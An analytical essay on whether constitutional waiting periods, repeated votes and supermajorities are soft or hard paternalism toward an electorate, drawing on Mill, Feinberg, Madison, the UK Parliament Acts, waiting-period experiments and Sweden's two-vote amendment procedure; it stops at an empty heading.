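# Waiting periods, repeated votes and supermajorities as soft paternalism toward a people

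## Soft and hard paternalism, and what they mean for a people

Many constitutions keep a grave decision from taking effect as soon as a majority of voters or their representatives approves it. Some impose a waiting period. Some make parliament vote twice, often with a general election in between, or require a confirmatory referendum, in which voters decide whether a measure parliament has approved takes effect. Others require a supermajority, such as 60 percent or two thirds of the votes, where an ordinary law needs only a bare majority. A proposal that falls short leaves the existing law in place.

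One common defense of waiting periods, repeated votes and supermajorities is that they are good for the people they constrain. Voters and legislators sometimes decide in anger or on false information, and a pause or a second vote may save them from a mistake. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning paternalism, and they disagree about when one adult may use it toward another. Their disagreement centers on a distinction that also helps to sort constitutional devices. A device may simply ensure that a choice is informed and settled, meaning its makers still hold it after time, information and debate, or it may block a choice that the people have really made.

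### The man on the bridge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) gives the usual definition, in which a state or a person interferes with someone against their will and defends the interference by claiming it will leave them better off or protect them from harm.

The classic example of soft paternalism comes from John Stuart Mill, who opposed almost all paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). If a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, Mill thought, a public officer or anyone else may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty. Liberty is doing what one desires, and "he does not desire to fall into the river", so turning him back serves a wish he already has.

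Mill narrowed the permission. If a fall is possible but not certain, only the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk, so the officer should warn him and let him go, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect. Mill applied the same reasoning to the sale of poisons. The law may force a seller to label the bottle, since no buyer can wish not to know that the contents are poisonous. But he objected to requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because this would always make poison expensive for people with a lawful use for it, and sometimes impossible to get.

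Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, drew a general distinction from such cases in *Harm to Self* (1986). Under soft paternalism, the state may stop people from harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary or "when temporary intervention is necessary to establish whether it is voluntary or not" (quoted in Trout 2007, *A Restriction Maybe, But Is It Paternalism?*). Under hard paternalism, the state may also protect competent adults from their voluntary choices because it thinks those choices are bad for them. Feinberg accepted soft paternalism and rejected hard paternalism.

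The allowance for temporary intervention matters for constitutions because it removes the need to prove in advance that anyone is confused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has used a version of Mill's example in which the walker speaks only Japanese and the passer-by cannot make the danger clear to him. A soft paternalist may hold him back by force for as long as it takes to learn whether he knows the bridge is unsafe. If he already knew, he has lost a few minutes, and Feinberg's rule does not let the passer-by hold him any longer.

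### When a choice is voluntary enough

Feinberg did not require perfectly voluntary choices, which hardly anyone makes. Richard Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* describes Feinberg's standard as a single scale that combines several possible defects. A choice scores lower if someone coerced the chooser, if it rests on a mistake about a relevant fact, if strong emotion or bad reasoning clouded it, or if the chooser did not think it through carefully. To meet the last condition, a chooser needs enough time.

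The greater the possible harm from a choice, and the harder it is to reverse, the more voluntary the choice must be before others have to respect it. Someone may buy a hat on impulse, but impulse is a poor basis for selling a house. A law that gives the seller a few days to withdraw therefore fits easily within soft paternalism.

The standard measures how a choice came about, so a foolish choice can pass it, and so can one the person will later regret. Arneson imagines young people who take up smoking because it suits their self-image, knowing that older smokers tend to wish they had never started. On Feinberg's view their choice still stands, since the present self has authority over the future one. The same holds for voters. A government can justify delaying the result of a referendum on soft grounds by saying it wants to find out whether people understood the question, but not by saying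 they will be sorry in ten years. A change of mind during the delay can still be evidence of how the choice came about. If support collapses within weeks, once a rumour has died down, that suggests the rumour produced it.

Trout would widen the list of defects that can make a choice less than voluntary to include the systematic errors of judgment that psychologists have found in ordinary, competent adults. He argues that correcting these errors may therefore not be paternalism at all. His test is whether the person would have decided otherwise if fully informed and aware of such biases. This test gives wide latitude to whoever does the correcting, because bias is so common that, if it is enough to make a choice less than voluntary, there are very few choices that others must respect.

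### The other "soft" paternalism

Economists often use "soft paternalism" in a different sense. In *Soft paternalism, merit goods, and normative individualism*, Kirchgässner (2015) sorts policies by their instruments. Hard paternalism uses commands and bans, medium paternalism uses taxes and subsidies, and soft or "libertarian" paternalism uses information and how officials or firms present options. The standard example is American company pension plans, where some firms enrol new employees automatically and let them opt out, while others wait for them to sign up. The options and the information are the same, but in a case study that Kirchgässner cites, automatic enrolment raised saving by about 50 percent at the start. The difference in participation disappeared after about three years.

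In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explains that such "nudges" are appealing because people may have good reasons to reject one and remain free to do so. Feinberg draws the distinction differently. Seizing a man by the arm is coercion, so it is hard paternalism by the economists' measure, but it is the model case of soft paternalism in Feinberg's sense. Waiting periods and supermajorities are not nudges either, because a voter who dislikes a two-thirds rule cannot opt out of it. Whether such a rule is soft depends on which choice it restrains and for how long, so Feinberg's sense is the useful one here.

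### Two objections to the distinction

Arneson thinks that Feinberg was wrong to rule out hard paternalism altogether. He argues that any right can be infringed slightly or severely. A seat belt law and a theocracy that dictates every important choice both limit people for their own good, but to very different degrees. He considers it fanatical to refuse absolutely when the interference is slight and the harm it prevents is enormous. One of his examples is a law that makes walkers wear bright red in the woods during the hunting season. Feinberg looked for ways to support the law without hard paternalism: some walkers do not think about the danger, hospitals have to treat the injured, and hunters suffer when they shoot someone. Arneson then supposes that every walker knows the risk and carries insurance, and that the hunters feel no guilt. The law still seems sensible to him, although the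 only reason left for it is the good of the walkers who do not want it.

By the last volume of his treatise, Feinberg accepted that paternalist reasons always have some weight, though rarely enough to override a person's autonomy, as Thaddeus Pope (2003) documents in *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism*. That leaves a strong presumption against hard paternalism, which is enough for judging constitutional rules. Arneson's example is persuasive largely because nobody disputes that being shot is harmful, whereas in politics voters are usually divided over whether a decision would do harm. Arneson also concedes that an argument about real policies would have to look different, because laws are blunt and officials make mistakes.

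Pope objects that Feinberg stretched the definition of soft paternalism until it covered interference that is really hard paternalism. This can easily happen when the standard rises with the stakes, because a critic who dislikes a choice can call the stakes high, raise the standard, and then find that the choice falls short. Pope would redraw the line and openly defend some hard paternalism under seven conditions, including strong evidence, a threat of significant harm, a high probability of success and the absence of any less restrictive alternative, such as soft paternalism.

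This complaint counts against careless use of the word "soft" more than against the distinction, which Pope keeps. Arneson's point that soft paternalists no longer have a theory of self-determination if they set the standard a choice must meet too high works in Feinberg's favour. The practical safeguard is to fix the standard before anyone knows which choices will fail it, and to allow any choice that meets it. If no electorate could ever be informed enough to change a particular law, the rule protecting that law is hard paternalism, even if its defenders call it soft.

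### From a person to a people

Feinberg explained a person's sovereignty by comparing it with a nation's, and Arneson uses the same comparison to argue against him. A nation's right to govern itself includes the right to govern itself badly, even on the basis of "dreams and delusions". Nobody thinks the United States may send troops into Mexico to stop the Mexican government from adopting policies based on demonstrably false theories, and nobody would first ask whether Mexico's choice was voluntary enough. A people therefore seems to have a stronger right against outsiders to make its own mistakes than Feinberg gave to a single person.

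Within a country the comparison is less simple, because a people has no single mind. Mill extended individual liberty to "any number of individuals" who regulate their joint affairs by mutual agreement, provided that those affairs concern nobody else. But mutual agreement requires everyone's consent, which an electorate almost never gives. David Estlund (2019), in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, doubts that a people is an agent with moral claims of its own. Even if it were, he adds, its self-government would not mean that each member governs himself. He describes democracy as "symmetrical subjection", in which everybody is under the power of everybody else, and no one has legal power over another that the other lacks in return. Those who lose a vote have to live with the result and, as Kirchgässner observes, help pay for it, so voting is never a purely private act like crossing a bridge.

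Grill (2018), in *Paternalism by and towards Groups*, examines group cases member by member. A measure may interfere with only some members, benefit only some, or meet with objections from only some. It may also be soft paternalism toward some members and hard paternalism toward others. Suppose a country votes by 52 to 48 percent to give up its currency, and its constitution delays the change for six months.

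- Some of the 52 percent believed a false story about the central bank. Toward them the delay is plainly soft.
- Others had studied the question for years. The delay costs them six months, and it remains soft toward them as long as it ends, because Feinberg's rule covers a temporary stop to find out. If the constitution blocked the change for good, it would be hard toward them.
- The 48 percent are glad of the delay. It is not against their will, so it is not paternalism toward them at all.

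Several philosophers have tried to give a single answer to whether a measure is paternalist toward a whole group. On what Grill calls the willing majority view, a measure that interferes with everyone and benefits everyone is not paternalist if most of them consent and it is meant to benefit them. Grill finds the cut-off at one half arbitrary. He also points out that people may consent for the sake of others they think unable to look after themselves, and so paternalize them. In a later seminar paper, *Paternalistic Voting* (2022), he raises the related possibility that voters act as paternalists when they support a policy that interferes with fellow citizens for those citizens' good. If a majority votes to ban alcohol for the drinkers' sake, a waiting period delays an act of paternalism.

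### Caplan's parallel and the democrat's replies

The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that people who accept paternalism toward individuals cannot easily reject it toward electorates. Most societies are willing to overrule a person when they are sure his choice is much worse for him than an alternative and persuasion has failed. They ban dangerous drugs, and they make workers pay into a pension scheme that no one may leave. Caplan argues that if this is right, it is hard to see why it would be wrong to stop a majority from choosing a policy that is surely much worse for the country, once persuasion has failed there too. A group's error can hurt everyone in it, so the case for stepping in looks stronger, if anything. The argument does not bind someone who opposes overruling individuals in the first place, since he can consistently oppose overruling electorates too.

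Brennan and Freiman (2022), in *Why Paternalists Must Endorse Epistocracy*, develop the same dilemma. Epistocracy is rule by those who know more, for example through extra votes for the well-informed. They expect voters to choose less carefully than shoppers do, because a smoker bears most of the harm of smoking, while a single vote almost never changes a result. One objection is that a vote with so little effect gives nobody a reason to interfere. They answer with a new version of Mill's bridge example, in which a hundred marathon runners are heading for a bridge that will collapse under more than ten, and nobody can warn them. No single runner makes much difference, but it still seems right to fence off the bridge. A post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, *Consistent Paternalists Should Back Restrictions on Voters, Too*, adds that democracies already limit voters for similar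 reasons. They deny children the vote, and the United States leaves interest rates to a central bank that voters do not control.

A democrat can accept paternalist laws because the people made them, without accepting a guardian over the people. Estlund's idea of symmetry gives one reason. When a parliament that everyone elects on equal terms passes a law on motorcycle helmets, the riders share in the power that restricts them. Overruling the electorate for its own good requires someone to have more power than the rest, which ranks some citizens above others. Kirchgässner makes a similar point about pensions and drug laws, which citizens can adopt to bind themselves, through votes or through representatives, without a higher authority imposing them.

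Another answer is that the guardian Caplan's argument begins with, someone who knows for sure that the choice is worse, is hard to find in politics. Critics of nudging, whose case Kirchgässner reports, have long pointed out that planners are prone to the same errors as everyone else. Estlund doubts that any test of competence could win general acceptance. If education earned extra votes, for example, people could reasonably suspect that the educated, as a group, are skewed in ways that cancel out their better knowledge.

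These replies do not settle the matter, as Estlund acknowledges. Nearly everyone agrees that children should not be allowed to vote, and so accepts that a large enough gap in competence can limit the right to an equal say. Estlund holds that democrats have to show why adult electorates are competent enough to keep that right, and cannot simply invoke a people's right to rule itself.

Caplan's argument concerns overruling people after persuasion has failed, which is hard paternalism. A waiting period or a second vote comes earlier and gives persuasion time to work. A democrat can accept such a device without accepting a guardian, and can even use Caplan's parallel to defend it. If it is permissible to stop a person briefly to find out what he knows, it is not obvious why it should be impermissible to do the same to a people.

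### Protecting others

Many of the same constitutional rules also have a non-paternalistic justification. Mill held that people are accountable for actions that harm the interests of others. Rules that stop a majority from stripping a minority of its rights, poisoning a neighbouring country's river or running up debts for citizens not yet born protect others from that majority. Feinberg gave the present self authority over its own future, but that authority does not extend to later generations, who are different people from today's voters.

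Grill's example shows how easily the two justifications merge. Suppose the first of three people wants to hit the second, the second wants to hit the third, and the third wants to hit the first. Someone who separates them benefits each of them against their will, but this is not paternalism, because each gains only from the restraint on somebody else. By contrast, separating two rival fans who both want a fight is paternalism, because the risk is part of what they want. Majority rule often resembles the first case. A supermajority requirement may protect each citizen from what the others would do, though all of them may resent it when their own side is winning.

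A rule may be justified both as a guard against haste and as protection for a minority, and it can succeed on one ground and fail on the other. A six-month delay may do a good deal to prevent haste, but it does little for a minority if the majority will still want the same thing when the delay ends. A two-thirds requirement can protect a minority of more than a third for as long as its members hold together, which makes it hard to present as a mere check on whether the majority has thought things through. Defenders of a device sometimes switch from one justification to the other when the first proves weak, so it helps to ask which one they rely on and whether the device suits it.

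### Four questions

Four questions help decide whether a waiting period, repeated vote or supermajority requirement is soft or hard paternalism. They combine Feinberg's rule with points that his critics and the democrats have raised, but none of these writers proposed them as a set.

- Is there reason to doubt that the choice is informed, free and considered?
- Can a persistent majority get through, meaning a bare majority that keeps the same view through every delay and repeated vote?
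- Does the device treat both outcomes alike, or does it make only change harder?
- Who adopted it, the people whom it restrains or somebody else?

In Mill's example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge, there is good reason to doubt that he knows the danger, because people rarely want to fall into rivers and he walks on as if the bridge were sound. A majority that persists after a delay or a repeated vote is like a walker who understands the warning and still wants to cross. If a fall is possible but not certain, Mill would let him go, so the initial stop was soft paternalism.

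In Mill's bridge example, the passer-by stops people who step onto the unsafe bridge but ignores those who turn back. He can justify this difference because waiting delays a crossing by only five minutes, while a fall cannot be undone. Feinberg's scale allows for it too, since it requires a choice to be more fully voluntary when the harm is irreversible. But if the walker were running from a fire, waiting would also be dangerous and the justification would fail. Politics is often like this, because a people that cannot change a bad law goes on living under it.

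The walker did not appoint the passer-by either. That is tolerable in an emergency that lasts a few minutes, and either man might do the same for the other. The restraint would be easier still to justify if the walker had asked a friend in advance to hold him back, as Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast. Philosophers call this precommitment, which means restricting one's own later options to guard against one's own expected errors. With a constitution, it is less clear that a people is restraining itself, because those who wrote the rule and those it later restrains may have been born a century apart.

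## Waiting periods: time between the decision and its effect

A waiting period comes closest to what the officer does in Mill's bridge example, since it stops people for a while and then lets them go on. Whether it really lets them go on depends on what starts the wait, how long it lasts, what must happen in the meantime, who may cut it short, and what follows if nobody acts at the end. Two rules that each impose a year's delay can differ so much on these points that one only postpones a decision while the other nearly prevents it.

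### How the House of Lords delays a bill

The British House of Lords has a power of delay with all of these parts. The Lords are the unelected second chamber of Parliament, and until 1911 they could veto any bill from the elected House of Commons. They blocked the government's budget in 1909, and the resulting conflict led to the Parliament Act 1911, which replaced the veto with a power of delay, according to the Institute for Government, a London think tank. The delay was two years at first. A second Act cut it to one year in 1949, and the Commons used the 1911 procedure to pass that Act, according to a UK Parliament library note.

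The procedure applies when the Lords fail to pass a bill. In *The assisted dying bill*, a briefing for the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, England and Fox (2026) list three ways this can happen. The Lords may vote the bill down, insist on amendments that the Commons will not accept, or not finish with it before the session ends. A session usually lasts about a year. Because running out of time counts as refusal, the Lords cannot permanently block a bill by doing nothing.

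The Commons must then pass the bill again in the next session. At least a year must pass between its second reading in the first session, when MPs vote on the general principle, and its third reading, the final vote, in the next one. The year therefore starts with an early vote in the Commons, and if the bill moves slowly, the year may be over before the Lords refuse it.

The second bill must be identical to the first, apart from minor updates and any amendments that the Lords agreed the first time. The Commons can attach "suggested amendments", but it has formally done so only twice, and the Lords have never accepted one. Requiring the same text stops the Commons from adding new provisions to the old bill to get them past the Lords. It also makes it hard for MPs to use what they have learned during the wait, because they must mostly accept or reject the old text as it stands.

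Only the Lords can cut the wait short, by passing the bill. UK Parliament lists three bills that they passed after the Commons sent them back for a second session, the last, in the 1970s, on the aircraft and shipbuilding industries. Under the Salisbury Convention, the Lords also do not vote down a government bill that the governing party promised in its election manifesto. Voters have already had a chance to think about such a bill, so there is less reason for a delay.

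If the Lords refuse a second time, the Speaker of the Commons certifies that the bill meets the conditions, and it goes to the monarch for assent unless the Commons decides otherwise. Inaction then favours the bill, whereas at the beginning of the second session it favours the status quo, because the bill dies if the Commons does not take it up again. According to the government pamphlet *Section 2 of the Parliament Act 1911* (2019), only seven bills have become law under that section, which covers nearly all bills. England and Fox give the same number for 2026.

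The Lords cannot delay bills on taxation and spending as they can other bills. The procedure does not cover a bill to extend the life of a parliament beyond five years, so the Lords keep their full veto over it. Without that veto, a majority that wanted to put off an election could wait out the Lords' delay and keep itself in office.

### Madison's argument for delay

The classic argument for a chamber that slows the people down dates from 1788, when Americans were debating whether to adopt their Constitution. In *The Federalist 63*, James Madison argued that a senate could defend the people "against their own temporary errors and delusions". (Scholars generally attribute the essay to Madison, though Alexander Hamilton also claimed it.) He thought that the community's considered view should always prevail in the end, but that people sometimes call for measures they will later be the first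 to regret. A respected body could then "suspend the blow meditated by the people against themselves" until they recovered their judgment. His example was Athens, which condemned citizens to drink hemlock one day and put up statues to them the next.

Madison wanted to suspend the people's decision and expected the suspension to end. This is soft paternalism toward a people, almost two centuries before Feinberg defined the term for individuals.

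Madison named three causes of such moments: passion, the prospect of some illicit advantage, and misrepresentation by people with an interest in the outcome. Delay affects them differently. Anger tends to fade on its own, but a false story may persist until somebody refutes it, and those who spread it can also use the extra time. The lure of illicit advantage will usually outlast the wait. He saw part of this problem, writing that the inhabitants of a large country are less likely to catch a violent passion from one another but may remain misled for longer.

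Madison's argument also fits the British procedure better than it fits the senate he was defending. The United States Senate can block a bill indefinitely, and the Constitution gives the House of Representatives no way to override it. Madison relied on politics instead. He predicted that the House, with the people on its side, would always be a match for the Senate, and he pointed out that even the hereditary British Lords had been unable to hold out against the Commons. But political pressure does not guarantee the people that the suspension will end.

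### When waiting is worth it

To see what a wait has to achieve, suppose a proposed law has a 70 percent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 30 percent chance of doing 20 units of harm. Adopting it now has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, so a majority that had to decide today should adopt it.

Suppose that waiting causes a loss of *c* and reveals which kind of law it is. The people will then adopt the law only if it is beneficial, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 − *c*, or 7 − *c*. This is better than the 1 they would expect from adopting it immediately as long as *c* is below 6, which is the expected harm that the wait prevents (0.3 × 20). If the wait reveals nothing, the people will adopt the law anyway and end up with 1 − *c*.

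Waiting is less valuable when the law is more likely to do good. If that chance is 90 percent, the law is worth 7 if it takes effect now and 9 − *c* if it takes effect after the wait, so waiting is better only if *c*, the loss from delay, is less than 2.

Real debates are also less reliable than this. A wait that exposes half of the bad laws and never discredits a good one is worth 4 − *c* in the original example, so it is better than adopting the law at once when *c* is below 3. If the debate also frightens people away from half of the good laws, the value drops to 0.5 − *c*, and adopting the law at once would be better even if *c* were zero.

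Sometimes the best way to learn about a law is to try it. Suppose the people could repeal the bad version after a year, having lost 3 units instead of 20. Adopting the law now would be worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 3 = 6.1, and waiting would be better only if the delay lost them less than 0.9 units. Waiting periods therefore make most sense when a decision is hard to reverse and people can learn something important about it beforehand. A country leaving a union may learn during the wait what terms its neighbours will offer, whereas a country changing its school curriculum will learn more by trying the change in a few schools.

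### Emergencies and waivers

In an emergency, the harm from waiting can outweigh anything people might learn in the meantime, so many waiting rules allow someone to waive them. But the majority that the rule should slow down is the one in a hurry, and it will usually believe that its business is urgent.

New York State's constitution requires that legislators have a bill on their desks for three days before the final vote, unless the governor certifies that an immediate vote is necessary. In 2013 Governor Andrew Cuomo used such a certificate for a gun control law, which the legislature passed within two days of its introduction. Supporters could argue that people would have rushed to buy guns during a longer debate, but a governor who wants a bill passed is a poor judge of whether its opponents need three days to read it.

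A constitution can let someone with no stake in the bill decide whether to waive the waiting period, or require a supermajority to declare an emergency. It can also let an urgent measure take effect at once but lapse after a few months unless the majority confirms it at the end of the ordinary waiting period. This last arrangement avoids most of the harm of delay but still makes the majority reconsider, and the majority gains nothing lasting by exaggerating the urgency. It works for a temporary border closure or a bank rescue, but not for a declaration of war, which no later vote can undo.

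### How a group can be short-sighted when no member is

Madison assumes that people make mistakes and later recover from them. A group can also behave inconsistently over time even if none of its members makes a mistake.

A hypothetical group has two members who discount the future at different rates. The patient member multiplies the value of a benefit by 0.9 for each period of delay, and the impatient one by 0.5. The group decides by averaging their valuations. It can have 10 today or 13 one period later. The 13 is worth 11.7 today to the patient member, who would wait, and 6.5 to the impatient member, who would not. The group's average is 13 × 0.7 = 9.1, so it takes the 10.

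If the whole choice lies ten periods in the future, the members disagree exactly as before, but the group now prefers to wait for the 13. Ten periods of discounting reduce any benefit to about a third of its value for the patient member and about a thousandth for the impatient one. His valuations now barely affect the average, so the group's preference follows hers. The group compares 10 with about 0.9 × 13, or 11.7.

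| Periods until the 10 is available | Value of the 10 to the group today | Value of the 13, one period later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 9.1 |
| 1 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, proved that this problem is general. If members discount the future differently, any method of combining their preferences that follows unanimous wishes and does not simply obey one member will be inconsistent over time. When the method adds up the members' valuations, the inconsistency is a bias toward the present. Jackson and Yariv also had people in a laboratory choose on behalf of others who differed in patience. Three quarters of these planners showed the same bias, and fewer than 2 percent were consistent over time.

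Deciding well in advance would help such a group choose the larger benefit, but only if the early decision is binding. If the group may choose again when the day comes, it will take the 10. Madison's remedy requires people to reconsider at the end of the delay, which in this case would bring the short-sightedness back. A constitution that combines a waiting period with a final vote therefore protects against anger but not against this kind of inconsistency.

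An early, binding decision is also unlikely to count as soft paternalism. Neither member is confused or hurried, and the impatient one would make the same choice however far off its effect was. Committing the group in advance gives more weight to the patient member.

Under majority voting, the result of a vote between the 10 and the 13 would not change with time, because no voter would ever switch. But Jackson and Yariv found that when there are many options, majorities can prefer one plan to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. A vote after a delay may then produce a new result because someone has put a different alternative on the ballot, even though no voter has learned anything. The reversal in the example is more likely where negotiators or officials balance several interests against one another, as governments do when they draw up a budget.

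### What happens when people have to wait

Two experiments and a large field study have examined waiting periods for individuals. In *Paternalism and Deliberation*, Grossmann (2026) studied the people who impose the wait. In November 2023 a representative sample of Americans, 2,702 of whom gave usable answers, made rules for players in a game. A player could open up to 25 boxes containing $20 each, but one box hid a "curveball" that wiped out all the player's winnings. Every rule-maker could cap the number of boxes the player could open. One group made rules for a player who decided at once, a second for a player who had to wait a day, and a third for a player who decided at once but could revise the choice the next day. A fourth group also chose whether the player had to wait.

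Rule-makers expected the average player to open about one box fewer after a day's thought, and most of them considered this an improvement. Yet they did not relax the cap for players who had the extra time. In the fourth group, 38.7 percent imposed the wait, and their caps were no looser than anyone else's. When a cap was the only option, 67.9 percent of rule-makers set one. When they could also impose a wait, 64.5 percent set a cap and another 13.5 percent imposed only the wait, so 78 percent interfered in some way. Grossmann concludes that waiting periods add to harder restrictions and do not replace them.

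This suggests that a delay may not satisfy people who would otherwise demand a ban. The experiment does not show whether waiting improves choices, because only four players played under the rules. The rule-makers' idea of an improvement is also questionable. They thought a player should open 9.6 boxes on average, but average winnings are highest at 12 or 13. A cautious player may reasonably stop earlier, but the rule-makers could not know how cautious their player was.

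Grossmann adds that a waiting period is not fully soft by Feinberg's standard, because it also delays people who have thought carefully. Feinberg's allowance for a temporary stop answers this objection when the wait is short and imposes little burden, but the objection becomes stronger as the wait gets longer.

In *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz used a large internet experiment to test whether time changes the decision itself. Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a prize and the other accepts or rejects. A rejection leaves both with nothing, so people who turn down an unfair offer give up their own share to punish the proposer. Some players divided cash, and others divided lottery tickets for a few large prizes. A 24-hour cooling-off period significantly reduced rejections among those playing for lottery tickets. Rejections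 were more common among those playing for cash, both before and after the wait.

The result partly fits Madison's hope that tempers cool. The players who still rejected an unfair cash offer a day later may have stayed angry, or they may have decided calmly that fairness was worth giving up the money. In the second case they resemble a persistent majority, and the wait served its purpose even though it didn't change their decisions.

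The field study concerns abortion in the United States. In 1992 the Supreme Court upheld a 24-hour waiting period in Pennsylvania, reasoning that it would help make the decision a considered one with little burden. The Court overturned that precedent in 2022. By 2018, 26 states had waiting periods. In 15 of them a woman could receive the required counselling remotely and make one trip to the clinic, while in the other 11 she had to go in person for the counselling and return later for the abortion.

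Myers (2021), in *Cooling off or Burdened?*, used data from 1992 onward to compare changes in abortions and births in states that introduced abortion waiting periods requiring one or two trips to a clinic with changes in other states. One-trip rules had little lasting effect. Two-trip rules reduced the abortion rate by 8.9 percent and raised births by 1.5 percent. They also raised second-trimester abortions by 19.1 percent, so they delayed many of the women who still had abortions.

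Fewer abortions might mean that some women used the time to reconsider, which is how several governors defended these laws. Myers tested this explanation. If it were right, the number of trips should matter little, and the effects should not depend on money or distance. But the number of trips made nearly all the difference, and births rose most in counties that were poor or far from a clinic. The surveys Myers reviews also give little support to the governors' explanation. About 90 percent of women were confident of their decision when they first contacted a provider, and in a study of 500 women in Utah, fewer than 5 percent became less certain because of the information visit and the wait. In a four-week study that the Bixby Center at the University of California, San Francisco, describes, certainty fell only among people still seeking an abortion, who may have been unsure from the start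 or have run into obstacles.

Because women had to attend in person, the day to think also meant a second absence from work and a second search for childcare. In the terms of the earlier example, the wait revealed little and *c* was high for the poorest women. Governments considering a waiting period should therefore take into account what people have to do during it as well as its length.

### From individuals to a people

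These findings apply only in part to a people. The waits in Grossmann's and Oechssler's studies lasted a day, while constitutional waits last months or years. The players had a direct stake in their decisions and could use the day to think. A voter, whose single vote rarely changes the result, has less reason to spend a waiting period studying the question. Voters also depend on what parties and newspapers tell them in the meantime. The finding about barriers applies more easily, because passing a law a second time takes legislative time, money and organisation, and some majorities have less of these than others.

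An assembly can also change its decision in a way that a person cannot, as the attempt to legalise assisted dying in England and Wales shows. In June 2025 the Commons passed a bill to let terminally ill adults get help to end their lives, by 314 votes to 291. Members of the Lords put down more than 1,200 amendments, and the bill ran out of time in April 2026. Lord Falconer, who supported it there, blamed "pure obstructionism by a small number" (Euronews, 2026), but a bill that runs out of time counts as refused whatever the reason. The Labour MP Lauren Edwards reintroduced it more than a year after MPs first voted for it. On 11 September 2026 the Commons voted it down by 286 to 270, according to Hits Radio's *MPs reject attempt to legalise assisted dying in England and Wales*.

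Nugent (2026), a commentator who favours the bill, reports in *UK End of Life Bill falls* that it had 44 fewer supporters than in June 2025, but also five fewer opponents. More than 50 Labour MPs missed the vote, compared with about 20 at each of the two earlier major votes. They included the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who announced that he was abstaining. This account is less flattering than the apparent explanation that the delay made the Commons think again, as Madison intended.

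Some of those who stayed away may have really changed their minds and come to doubt the bill's safeguards. Others may have been tired of the subject or anxious to avoid another quarrel. It is impossible to tell from the vote how many there were of each. A person who loses interest in a plan during a waiting period has at least made that decision himself, but a majority can disappear while very few of its members come to believe they were wrong. A delay therefore tests how well supporters hold together as well as whether they have thought the matter through.

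### Doubt, persistence and equal treatment

The Lords can delay a decision by the Commons without showing that anything was wrong with it. The chambers may disagree only because different parties are strong in each, so their disagreement is weak evidence of error, although a year's delay needs less justification than a veto would. Some waits apply to a whole class of decisions and need no evidence about any particular one. For example, Italy's parliament must leave at least three months between its two votes on a constitutional amendment. Such a rule is reasonable if mistakes in that class are serious and a short wait is likely to expose some of them.

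In principle, a persistent majority in the Commons can always overcome the Lords' opposition. The Commons even used the Parliament Act to shorten the Lords' power of delay in 1949, and opponents of the 2004 ban on hunting with dogs challenged that change in court and lost. But a majority can run out of time. The Hansard Society's *Two Houses go to war* (2024) calculates that the Act's conditions let the Lords delay a bill for at least 13 months. When the government was trying to pass its bill declaring Rwanda a safe destination for asylum seekers, only nine months remained before Parliament had to dissolve, so it could not use the Act before the election. In the last year of a parliament, then, the Lords can stop a bill unless the next Commons also wants it.

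The Act allows for that case, because the two sessions may belong to different parliaments. A majority that wins the election can pass its bill again, and one that loses can hardly complain that the Lords overruled the people. Sweden requires an election between parliament's two votes on a constitutional amendment. The wait remains soft as long as the returning majority can pass its bill. Private members' bills, such as the one on assisted dying, are in a weaker position. England and Fox point out that the backbencher in charge cannot set aside time in the Commons or table the necessary motions, so even a majority may depend on a government that would prefer to avoid the subject.

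A delay can also outlast the chance to act, as when a pregnancy advances past the legal limit or another country withdraws its offer of a treaty. The law with a 90 percent chance of doing good was worth 7 now and 9 after a wait that caused no losses. If the chance of losing the opportunity during that wait is more than two in nine, or about 22 percent, waiting is a mistake. A rule that ignores such deadlines is hard paternalism toward anyone whose deadline falls within the wait, however short, because it leaves them free to decide only after the option is gone.

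A delay by the Lords always leaves the existing law in force, though it does not favour one party's programme by design, because the Lords can hold up a repeal as easily as a new law. Keeping the old law is reasonable when another year under it does little harm and the new one would be hard to undo. A state cannot go a year without its budget, which helps to explain why taxation and spending are exempt from the delay. Assisted dying is a harder case, because both delaying the law and passing it risk irreversible harm. Nobody can undo an assisted death that should not have happened, which is a strong reason to wait. But Nugent reports that in the September debate the MP Claire Hazelgrove described how her 61-year-old mother had secretly ended her life alone at home because the law prevented her family from helping. Most of the harm from another year's delay falls on people in her mother's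 position, and some of them will die before it ends.

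## Voting twice with an election in between

The MPs who rejected assisted dying in September 2026 were largely the same people who had approved it in June 2025, because no general election took place between the two votes. Sweden's parliament, the Riksdag, by contrast, must vote for a constitutional amendment twice with a general election in between, so supporters need a majority in two parliaments.

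### The Swedish procedure

*The Instrument of Government* (1974) allows the Riksdag to amend any of the four fundamental laws that make up the Swedish constitution by passing an identically worded proposal twice. The second vote can take place only after an election, once the new Riksdag has convened. Both votes have required only a bare majority, although Sweden is moving to a two-thirds requirement.

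The Riksdag's *Constitutional amendments pending decision* explains that the procedure protects democracy and gives members time to think through the consequences before they change anything. Giving members time to think is a soft paternalist reason, but protecting democracy can also mean protecting others from a majority that wants to rewrite the rules in its own favour.

A minority can also put the amendment to the voters. Within fifteen days of the first vote, a tenth of the 349 members can propose a referendum, and if at least a third of all members (117) support the motion, the referendum takes place on election day. Voters can only reject the amendment, not enact it. Rejection requires a majority of No votes in the referendum, and those votes must also exceed half of the valid votes in the general election.

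Suppose six million people cast valid votes in the election. If all of them also vote in the referendum, the No side needs just over three million votes, a bare majority, to defeat the amendment. If only 4.8 million vote in the referendum, the No side still needs more than three million, which is more than 62.5 percent. If it falls short, the amendment goes to the new Riksdag, which may still reject it.

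For some other decisions, Swedish law accepts a large majority in place of a second vote. The Riksdag can transfer powers to the European Union in a single vote if three quarters of those voting and more than half of all members agree, or it can use the two-vote procedure. The drafters evidently thought a very large majority in one vote justified about as much confidence as a bare majority in two.

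### The amendments of 2026

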